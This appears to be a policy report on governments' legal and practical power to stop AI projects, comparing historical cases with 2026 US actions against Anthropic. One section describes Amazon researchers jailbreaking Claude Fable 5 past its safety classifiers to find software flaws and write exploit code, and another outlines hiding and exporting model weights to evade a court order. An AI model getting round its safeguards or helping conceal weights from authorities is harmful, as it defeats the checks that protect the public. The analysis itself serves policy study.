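Due process normally entitles a company to know the case against it and respond before the government acts. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up its wind farms near a Navy site. The court said Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had received no detailed written support for the government's concerns, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It might therefore have made a similar challenge. If it had won, the government would have had to show its evidence, but not necessarily withdraw the order.

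### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union has clearer legal power over AI models than the United States does. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's sale in Europe or make the developer withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows it will. But the developer does not need permission to proceed, and the Act mostly does not regulate research before release. An American company could also stop selling in Europe and continue developing its model.

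China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The 2023 rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the public, so on paper China also regulates release more than training. In practice, a Chinese company would have great difficulty defying the Communist Party, and a court would be very unlikely to protect it.

Britain has no licensing law for frontier AI, but its Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. Ministers can use these regulations to prohibit specified activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Nobody has used the law against an AI project,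 but its wording seems broad enough to let ministers stop one for a few weeks. American federal law has no equally general power.

### Twelve researchers and some rented chips

Suppose twelve researchers in the United States are training a model on a few hundred chips they rent from an American cloud company. Seven are citizens, two are permanent residents and three are on work visas. They take no government money and plan to keep their results secret. Officials find out and want them to stop.

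| Power | What officials could do |
|---|---|
| Export control | Forbid the group to share its technology with the three visa holders |
| Defense Production Act | Make the cloud company serve a military customer first |
| Emergency economic powers | Freeze the project's money, if they can point to a foreign threat |
| Secrecy order | Nothing, unless the group applies for a patent |
| Supply-chain designation | Nothing, because the group sells nothing to the military |
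| Taking with compensation | Take the model and pay for it, if Congress has authorised this |

Export controls would affect the group first, because a letter imposing them could arrive within days and would be binding immediately. The three members on visas would have to stop working on the model, but the other nine could continue. Losing the three might ruin the project if one of them had the crucial idea. If all twelve members were citizens or permanent residents, the letter would have no effect.

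The group's secrecy makes the letter more effective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If the group had planned to publish everything, the three visa holders could probably have kept working. Officials who feared the method would then have needed a court order to stop its publication, which they probably would not have gotten.

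Taking away the chips would affect all twelve. The November 2026 rule that Lau and colleagues describe applies to Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad, so it would not affect Americans renting chips at home. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could place a military order with the cloud company large enough to displace the group. The company might also cancel the contract without an order if officials called with concerns. The group could look for another supplier, and neither method would work if it owned its chips and kept them in the office.

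The proposed FRONTIER Act might not help either. It targets developers of the largest and most capable models, so it may not cover twelve people with a few hundred chips. If their method were unusually efficient, they could build something dangerous without meeting a definition that depends on size.

### Copies that survive the order

A government's practical power to stop a project can be greater or less than its legal power. The June 2026 order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the two models off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says that the government relies on "emergency export controls and closed-door pressure" because it has no standard way to judge the risks of frontier models. These methods work well on a company with famous executives, known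 buildings and shareholders who want it to stay on good terms with Washington.

A small group can obey an order in public and secretly keep a copy of its model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 19 minutes. A judge can order the researchers to delete every copy and jail them for contempt if they refuse, but has to know that a hidden copy exists to enforce the order against it. The three visa holders could also go home, where American orders would be much harder to enforce, and rebuild the model from memory.

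Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. That is probably right once a model has left the group that built it, but officials can do more before then. Further training may need hundreds of chips, and an order that cuts them off would leave the group with an unfinished model. Running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips, so the same order would be much less effective a month after training ended.

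## Did governments suppress earlier technologies built outside their control?

Governments have faced other technologies that private people were building, or might soon build, without government consent. Six of these disputes, over atomic energy, encryption, a private rocket company, a gun designer, Facebook's planned currency and a Chinese payments company, offer a rough test of the expectation that the state steps in. The outcomes varied, with the government getting its way in ten days in one dispute and failing to stop one programmer in another.

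### Atomic energy

When the Second World War ended, no private group was trying to build an atomic bomb, and the US government owned the plants, the material and most of the knowledge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, largely kept private business out of the field. It made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who already held fissionable material had to give it up in return for compensation. The Act also made it a crime to make an atomic weapon without the Commission's permission.

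The Act allowed some research. Universities and companies could run plants too small to produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The Commission could also give researchers material, but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon.

Congress was stricter about information, partly because a Soviet spy ring came to light in Canada while Congress was debating the bill. The Act covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, whoever had produced it, until the Commission released it. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison, and could be sentenced to death if they did so to injure the United States. Anyone who invented something useful for producing fissionable material had to report it within 60 days, so officials did not have to wait for a patent application, as they must before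 imposing a secrecy order.

Congress relaxed government control of civilian uses in 1954 by letting private companies run licensed reactors, and the U.S. Code now exempts licensed plants from government ownership. But no private group is known to have built an atomic bomb. The law is only part of the reason, because enriching uranium took enormous factories that a small group could not have afforded or hidden.

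Information about the bomb was much harder to control. In 1950 the Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 printed copies of an issue that contained an article on the hydrogen bomb. This worked because the publisher agreed. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, from publishing such an article, but its editors objected.

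Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate science courses, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had spent six months working this out from encyclopedias, visits to weapons factories and interviews. The judge, Warren (1979), recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked officials to check its accuracy. On 2 March they offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day, ten days after officials received the article, Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the secret parts. He issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March.

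Warren did not think the article would enable its readers to build a bomb, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work. He gave the most weight to the "disparity of risk": a mistaken ban could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. A judge who reasons this way will act on a small probability of disaster, whereas an official who fears being blamed for a false alarm may wait.

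The injunction lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar information. The lawsuit had made the secret easier to guess. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court statements had tacitly confirmed Morland's design. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described what he had deduced in a letter to another senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in California, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter. Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* gives the *Press Connection*'s circulation as 11,398.

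The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then the case had cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, so no higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes the injunction as one of the few American court orders to stop a story before publication.

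Morland (1999), in *The Holocaust Bomb*, argues that the danger was imaginary. He points out that the five countries that had acknowledged having hydrogen bombs before his article were still the only ones two decades later, and that control has to rest on nuclear materials rather than information. He was a defendant, and his evidence doesn't rule out that the article helped someone. North Korea, for example, has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. But he and Warren agreed that a country needs far more than the design to build a hydrogen bomb.

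### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign counterparts did most of the advanced work on encryption. In November 1976, two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. Within a year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a practical system based on similar ideas. The NSA feared that foreigners would adopt codes it could not break.

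In July 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that presenting encryption research to foreigners might violate the laws on arms exports. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Because of his letter, the MIT researchers delayed mailing copies of their paper, and at a conference that October Hellman presented his students' papers for them, on the advice of university lawyers. But prosecutors charged nobody, and a journal published the MIT paper early in 1978. The government put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions that year and withdrew both after publicity. By 1981 the NSA had settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could show it their papers before publication.

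Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already worked out much the same ideas between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept their work completely secret until 1997, but the academics made the discovery independently.

The next dispute was over a finished program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), free encryption software written by Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado. A 1991 Senate bill proposed that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could read people's messages, and Zimmermann wanted the public to have PGP before any such law passed. Friends put it on the internet that June, and it soon spread abroad. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime.

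Customs investigators first questioned Zimmermann in February 1993, about 20 months after the release. Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. They could have jailed him if they had won a conviction, but they had no way to recall the copies. In 1995 MIT Press also published the program's source code as a book, which foreigners could buy and scan.

The same export rules had much more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had offices and shareholders in the United States, so it obeyed rules that Zimmermann's admirers could ignore. It offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. In August 1995 a French computer scientist took eight days to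 break a message encrypted with the weaker version.

The government loosened the export rules in stages. President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and from January 2000 companies could export most strong encryption after a single official review. Software companies had lobbied for this because foreign competitors could sell products that they could not, and campaigners had challenged the rules in court. The controls probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, which had some value for an agency that intercepts foreign communications, but they did not stop determined people from getting it.

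### A rocket company in Zaire

The engineer Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG in Stuttgart in the mid-1970s to launch satellites privately. He planned to mass-produce one simple rocket unit, a tube 27 centimetres wide and 16 metres long, and bundle dozens or hundreds of them. OTRAG expected this to cut launch costs to about a tenth. West Germany had no suitable launch site, so the company leased a remote area of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, from President Mobutu. The lease covered about 100,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Portugal.

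OTRAG flew three test rockets in Zaire in 1977 and 1978. A rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead, and the Soviet Union accused West Germany of using the company to develop missiles. Neighbouring countries protested too. France was uneasy about German long-range rockets and was leading the development of Ariane, a launcher backed by European governments. Mobutu ended the arrangement in 1979.

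OTRAG moved to Libya and resumed testing in 1981, but soon left under further pressure. The move probably made the original worry worse, since Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya, wanted missiles and reportedly kept some of the equipment. OTRAG launched its last rocket from Sweden in 1983 and never reached orbit.

The company clearly lost its launch sites because of foreign governments, but that may not be the only reason it failed. In Zaire it had flown bundles of only four tubes, and it still had to get far larger bundles to work before it could launch a satellite.

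### The death of Gerald Bull

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, thought a big enough gun could fire satellites into orbit. In the 1960s the American and Canadian governments funded his experiments, and one of his guns fired a projectile to a height of about 180 kilometres. After they withdrew their support, he sold artillery designs privately. He spent a few months in an American prison for illegally supplying South Africa, then moved to Brussels.

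In 1988 Bull began building giant guns for Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The prototype had a barrel 46 metres long, and the full-size version would have had one about 156 metres long and a metre wide inside. He also helped Iraq improve its missiles. Israel had more reason to worry about the missiles, because the largest gun would have been fixed in place and easy to bomb.

On 22 March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his flat in Brussels. The killer reportedly left a large sum of cash on him, which makes robbery an unlikely motive. Many writers blame Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but writers have also suspected Iran, Iraq and several other governments. Israel has never admitted to the murder, and nobody has stood trial. It is weak evidence of what states do to private weapon builders, because nobody has proved that a state was behind it.

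British officials' actions are much better documented. About three weeks after the murder, customs officers at an English port seized parts of the large gun's barrel, which the exporters had described as petrochemical pipes. The British manufacturers and a member of parliament had contacted the government about the orders in 1988, so officials took nearly two years to act. Iraq never completed the large gun, and United Nations inspectors had the remaining parts destroyed after the 1991 Gulf War.

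Bull's company was private, but he was working for a government. He escaped Western control by finding another state as a customer, much as OTRAG had done in Zaire and Libya.

### Facebook's currency

Facebook announced Libra, a planned digital currency for its roughly 2.4 billion users, on 18 June 2019. Libra would be backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies and run by a Swiss association, with Facebook and 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, as its first members. Officials feared that Libra would weaken central banks' control over money, help criminals move funds and spread to millions of people before anybody could regulate it. The French finance minister objected on the day of the announcement, and the head of the US House committee that oversees finance asked Facebook to stop work.

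Although no law banned Libra, two senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe on 8 October, warning that regulators could look more closely at all their payment business if they took part. All three had withdrawn by 11 October. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that the company would not take part in a launch anywhere in the world without American regulators' approval.

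That promise gave the regulators a veto. The association scaled back its plan, renamed the currency Diem and moved to the United States, where Silvergate, a small Californian bank, was to issue it. The regulators never gave their approval, and in January 2022 Silvergate bought the technology for about $200 million.

Officials had stopped Facebook from issuing the currency, but the association had published the code, and former Facebook engineers used parts of it in new cryptocurrencies. Over the same period Tether, a digital dollar from a much smaller issuer based outside the United States, grew from less than $4 billion in circulation to more than $75 billion. In 2025 Congress passed a law to license private digital dollars.

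### Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app that hundreds of millions of Chinese people used, and had also become a very large lender. By 2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. Only about 2% of that was its own money, and banks and investors supplied the rest. Officials had known for years that the banks would bear most of the losses if many borrowers stopped paying.

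On 24 October 2020, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, complained in a speech in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation and that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. For some of its lending, Ant might have needed 15 times as much of its own money. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the company's sale of at least $34 billion in shares, which would have been the largest in history.

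Ten days had passed since the speech. A state can act that quickly when it already supervises a company and no court is likely to intervene. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that some of Ant's investors had links to political families who were potential rivals of President Xi Jinping. If that is right, these connections may have hurt the company more than they helped it.

The Chinese government used great force to steer Ant, but it did not suppress or close the company, and Alipay still operates. Regulators made Ant restructure under closer supervision, Ma gave up control in 2023, and the company paid a fine of nearly $1 billion that year.

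### Comparing the cases

The table lists the two disputes over atomic energy separately, and likewise the two over encryption, because the disputes in each pair ended differently. "Delay" means the time from when officials knew, or had good reason to know, until they acted.

| Case | Size of builder | Delay | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | No private builder yet | 1 year after Hiroshima | State ownership by law | The monopoly on weapons lasted |
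| *The Progressive*, 1979 | A writer and a small magazine | 10 days | Court order | Publication about six months late |
| Academic encryption, 1977 | A few university researchers | About 8 months | Legal warnings, secrecy orders | The research spread |
| PGP, 1991 | One programmer and his friends | About 20 months | Criminal investigation | No charges; the program spread |
| OTRAG, 1979 | A small company | About 2 years | Diplomatic pressure on the host | Lost its sites; never reached orbit |
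| Gerald Bull, 1990 | A small company working for Iraq | Almost 2 years (Britain) | Customs seizure; murder by persons unknown | The large gun was never finished |
| Libra, 2019 | Facebook and 27 partners | Same day | Pressure on partners, approval withheld | Facebook gave up after 2½ years |
| Ant Group, 2020 | More than 10,000 employees | 10 days after the speech | Share sale suspended, new rules | The company continued under tighter control |

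Whether a project was stopped depended less on how quickly its opponents acted than on how much work the builder had left. The American government went to court within days to stop *The Progressive* and still failed, while OTRAG's opponents took two years and succeeded. OTRAG was a long way from orbit when it lost its site, but PGP was finished and on the internet before Customs opened its investigation.

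The size of the builder also explains less than one might expect. OTRAG and Bull's company were small, and both failed because they relied on launch sites and steel barrels, which can't be copied and passed on like software. Encryption software is easy to copy, yet the export rules worked fairly well on Netscape, which needed the government's permission to do business. Governments had the most trouble stopping builders whose product anyone could copy and who needed no bank, licence or foreign host.

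Copying makes a program much harder to suppress. If officials have a 95% chance of destroying any one copy, and the chances are independent, they will destroy all of 100 copies only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Needing permission makes a builder easier to stop. If a builder needs ten approvals and has an 80% chance of getting each, it will get all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). In practice the chances are not independent, because one seized computer may reveal where other copies are, and regulators talk to each other.

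In most of these disputes, the government wanted the technology for itself or for builders it trusted. The United States kept making hydrogen bombs, the NSA kept using encryption, and France was building its own launcher. China was testing a digital currency when it halted Ant's share sale. Governments mainly objected to who would control the technology, which fits the view that a state would rather own or license a powerful AI than do without it.

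### Why the cases give no success rate

The share of successes in the table is a poor estimate of the chance that a state would stop an AI project. These cases are well known because they involved public disputes, and they leave out the many private technologies, such as personal computers, that governments let companies build freely. Even in a random sample of six cases, four successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96% for the true success rate.

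Suppression that succeeds early may also leave nothing for historians to find. For example, governments might try to stop 100 private projects, quietly end 60 and fail to stop the other 40. If the public heard about 10% of the projects that ended quietly and 90% of those that survived, it would know of 6 successes and 36 failures. Governments would seem to have succeeded 14% of the time, although the real figure was 60%.

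Governments have kept large secrets of this kind. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and rigged some of the machines so they could read the messages. Journalists had suspected the company for years, but the ownership became public only in 2020. Many of the thousands of patent secrecy orders also conceal what they restrict. Private groups may have given up after a quiet visit from officials or a generous job offer, but we can't tell how many.

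The bias could also run the other way. Governments publicize some of their successes, as customs officers do with seized weapons, and a private group that escaped notice would not appear in the records either.

These cases are also an imperfect guide because none of the builders had a product that could help them resist the state, as transformative AI might. Zimmermann's program protected messages, but it could not hack the customs service or plan his defence. A hydrogen bomb is powerful enough to do that, but Morland had only a description of one. Officials might also try much harder to stop transformative AI than they did to stop a magazine or a currency.

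### Which parts of AI resemble which case

Training a frontier model is most like producing fissionable material, since both need scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and a fixed site. A government that wanted to copy the 1946 Act could own or license all large clusters and exempt small ones for research. But physics more or less fixes the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it fell 6-fold a year, a limit set 100 times below the dangerous level would become unsafe after about two and a half years. Chips also have millions of ordinary uses, so a government could not confiscate them all as easily as Congress took over the country's plutonium.

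Like OTRAG, a company that trains models abroad depends on its host government, which other countries can pressure, as the Soviet Union pressured Zaire. The company may then move its work to a host that cares less about safety. To prevent this, a government would need the main chipmaking countries to cooperate so that the company could not get equipment at its next site.

A new training method is more like Morland's article or the Stanford researchers' discovery. If other people are close to the same idea, stopping one group may gain only months, though months may still matter when AI is improving quickly. A public order could even help the others by confirming that the method works, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed Morland's design. Warren's reassurance about the basement would also not apply if Steven Byrnes is right that a few people with very little compute could build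 superintelligence, because knowing the method would be most of what they needed.

Once training is finished, the weights can spread as PGP did, and neither the builder nor a government can take them back after they are published. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest models need expensive hardware that officials can look for. Zimmermann also wanted everybody to have his program. A secret group that hopes to keep its advantage will make few copies, so police who learn about it early have a much better chance of stopping it than Customs had of stopping PGP.

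Frontier companies do business more like Facebook and Ant. They need investors, banks, cloud providers and customers, most of whom would rather avoid a dispute with a government. Officials could pressure these partners or delay a share sale without passing a law against AI. This would work best while the company was still raising money for chips. A company that already owned its data centres and used its best model only for internal research would need fewer outsiders, and a small group with its own computers would need hardly any.

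However, a small group might depend on two or three people, as Bull's gun projects depended heavily on him. A government could exploit this without killing anyone, by hiring the most important researcher or refusing to renew a visa. A frontier company with thousands of employees could replace almost anyone it lost.

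## Has any government stopped an AI company?

Governments have taken AI products away from users several times, but by early December 2026 there was no public record of a government stopping a company from training a model. The United States acted against Anthropic twice that year. In the first dispute, the Pentagon wanted the company's model, Claude, to do more than the company allowed. In the second, the Commerce Department restricted two new versions of Claude three days after their launch.

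### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It would not let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

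In the last week of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since carrying out either one would have hurt Anthropic.

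Hegseth never used the Act. If he had, he would have come close to seizing Claude, because the government would have decided what the model did for the armed forces, even though Anthropic would still have owned it.

When the deadline passed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On 3 March, Hegseth signed a formal finding that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Some accounts date the finding to 5 March, when it became public. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

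Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The law behind it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

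On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. It also rejected Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon had acted before hearing from the company. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced restrictions it disliked.

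On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon reached its "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

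The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude and was not trying to reduce AI development. In this report's terms, it was steering Anthropic, by ending its own purchases and pressing its contractors to end theirs. This barely affected the company's ability to build models. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. According to MeriTalk, the former officials pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model.

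The dispute supports the view that an army would rather use a powerful AI than stop it, though nobody involved claimed that Claude could defeat the army.

### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts.

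Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around some of these safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's report reached the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a rule about technology that could help an adversary's military intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. As Harvard Law Review points out, that rule concerns users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners, including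 a British hospital that wanted to check its software or a Canadian student in Boston.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which of its users were foreign. The company could disobey, build an identity check that evening, or turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that it was turning off both models and leaving its others running.

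The public record doesn't show whether Lutnick foresaw this. If he did, he used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans too, which no federal law allowed him to do directly.

### Was the danger real?

Officials feared that hostile users would jailbreak Fable and gain the hacking skills Anthropic had described as dangerous. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced them this was about to happen.

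Anthropic replied that the trick amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model. Anthropic conceded that the request was a borderline case that its safeguards should have blocked. But it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous skills, and that no frontier company could release anything if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

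Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests deserve some caution, but CyberScoop also thought it odd that the government had acted over skills that were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. A small hole in the safeguards does little harm by itself. Officials could still have reasonably feared that it was a sign someone would soon find a larger one, and the government could not take back whatever a foreign hacker had learned in the meantime.

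In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers from the center have since agreed that both the original safeguards and the new ones were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true only if the testers changed their minds or Lutnick feared something that strong safeguards could not rule out.

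Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that the company failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentions no such request and describes the government's evidence as verbal. If Politico is right, officials first tried to persuade the company and issued the order only when that failed.

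### The role of Amazon's chief executive

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. At the House hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

Amazon's motives are unclear. It builds its own AI models, so it might gain from a rival's trouble. But it had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold Claude to its own cloud customers, so a shutdown would cost it money. It may simply have worried about what its researchers had found.

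The report suggests that governments may depend on outside companies to notice a model's risks. Anthropic had worked with American and British government testers for weeks before the launch, and the models still went on sale. Officials became alarmed only after Amazon had examined the finished product, which it could do because Fable was on sale. Amazon's researchers could not have tested a model that Anthropic used only internally, and they would have had even less chance of testing a secret team's model.

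### Why it took only three days

The letter had no interagency review, though scholars of bureaucracy would expect several agencies to argue over a decision like this one. Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but a letter telling one company that it needs a licence does not require their formal approval.

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned whether the order was lawful. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same skills, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted an answer by 26 June.

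The speed came from the method and a minister's personal attention. Kessler's bureau was otherwise slow. At the July hearing, a Republican member complained that it had not acted on a list of high-risk industries that four committee chairmen had sent the previous October. It had also added no one to its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008. An official who can act alone may need only a day or two when a case already worries the minister, but a danger that no minister has heard of would go through the bureau's usual slow process.

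### How the models came back

A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the dispute ended before any court could settle the matter for Anthropic, which did not sue.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. The public regained access to Fable the next day.

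By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's trick more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter, describes complaints that the model would no longer answer basic biology questions and that coding had become more restricted.

Anthropic also published a list of commitments to the government. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, give government researchers computing power and help from its staff, and work with other companies on a common, voluntary standard. Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had already let government testers examine its models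 for nearly two years.

The company had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear rules that applied equally to every developer. Christopher Padilla, who had managed export controls under President George W. Bush, similarly criticized the administration's approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking." He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped Fable was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China.

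Lutnick suppressed a product for 18 days. He ended up steering Anthropic instead, getting a stricter filter and better access to its next model. In effect, his order gave Anthropic a strong reason to provide the early access that Trump's executive order of 2 June had only requested.

### Access, not training

The restriction applied to the export, transfer and release of two named models, Fable and Mythos. Lutnick did not limit the calculations Anthropic could run, the chips it could use or the new models it could train. Anthropic's American staff could have kept working with both models throughout.

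The company's foreign employees lost access for two weeks, which is the only way the order might have slowed research. If Lutnick had extended the restriction to every advanced model and kept it for a year, a company with many foreign researchers might have had to reorganise its laboratory.

The order therefore targeted a fairly late stage of the work. If Anthropic had built a much more dangerous model and kept it for internal use, there would have been no customers to cut off. The same letter would have barred foreign staff from the model, but other employees could still have used it, including for research on its successor.

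### The request to OpenAI

At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, its next family of models. OpenAI began with a preview, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls "government-mandated", though no law required the company to agree to the request. By late June OpenAI was complaining that the government's reviews were not sustainable, Axios reported. It released the models widely in July.

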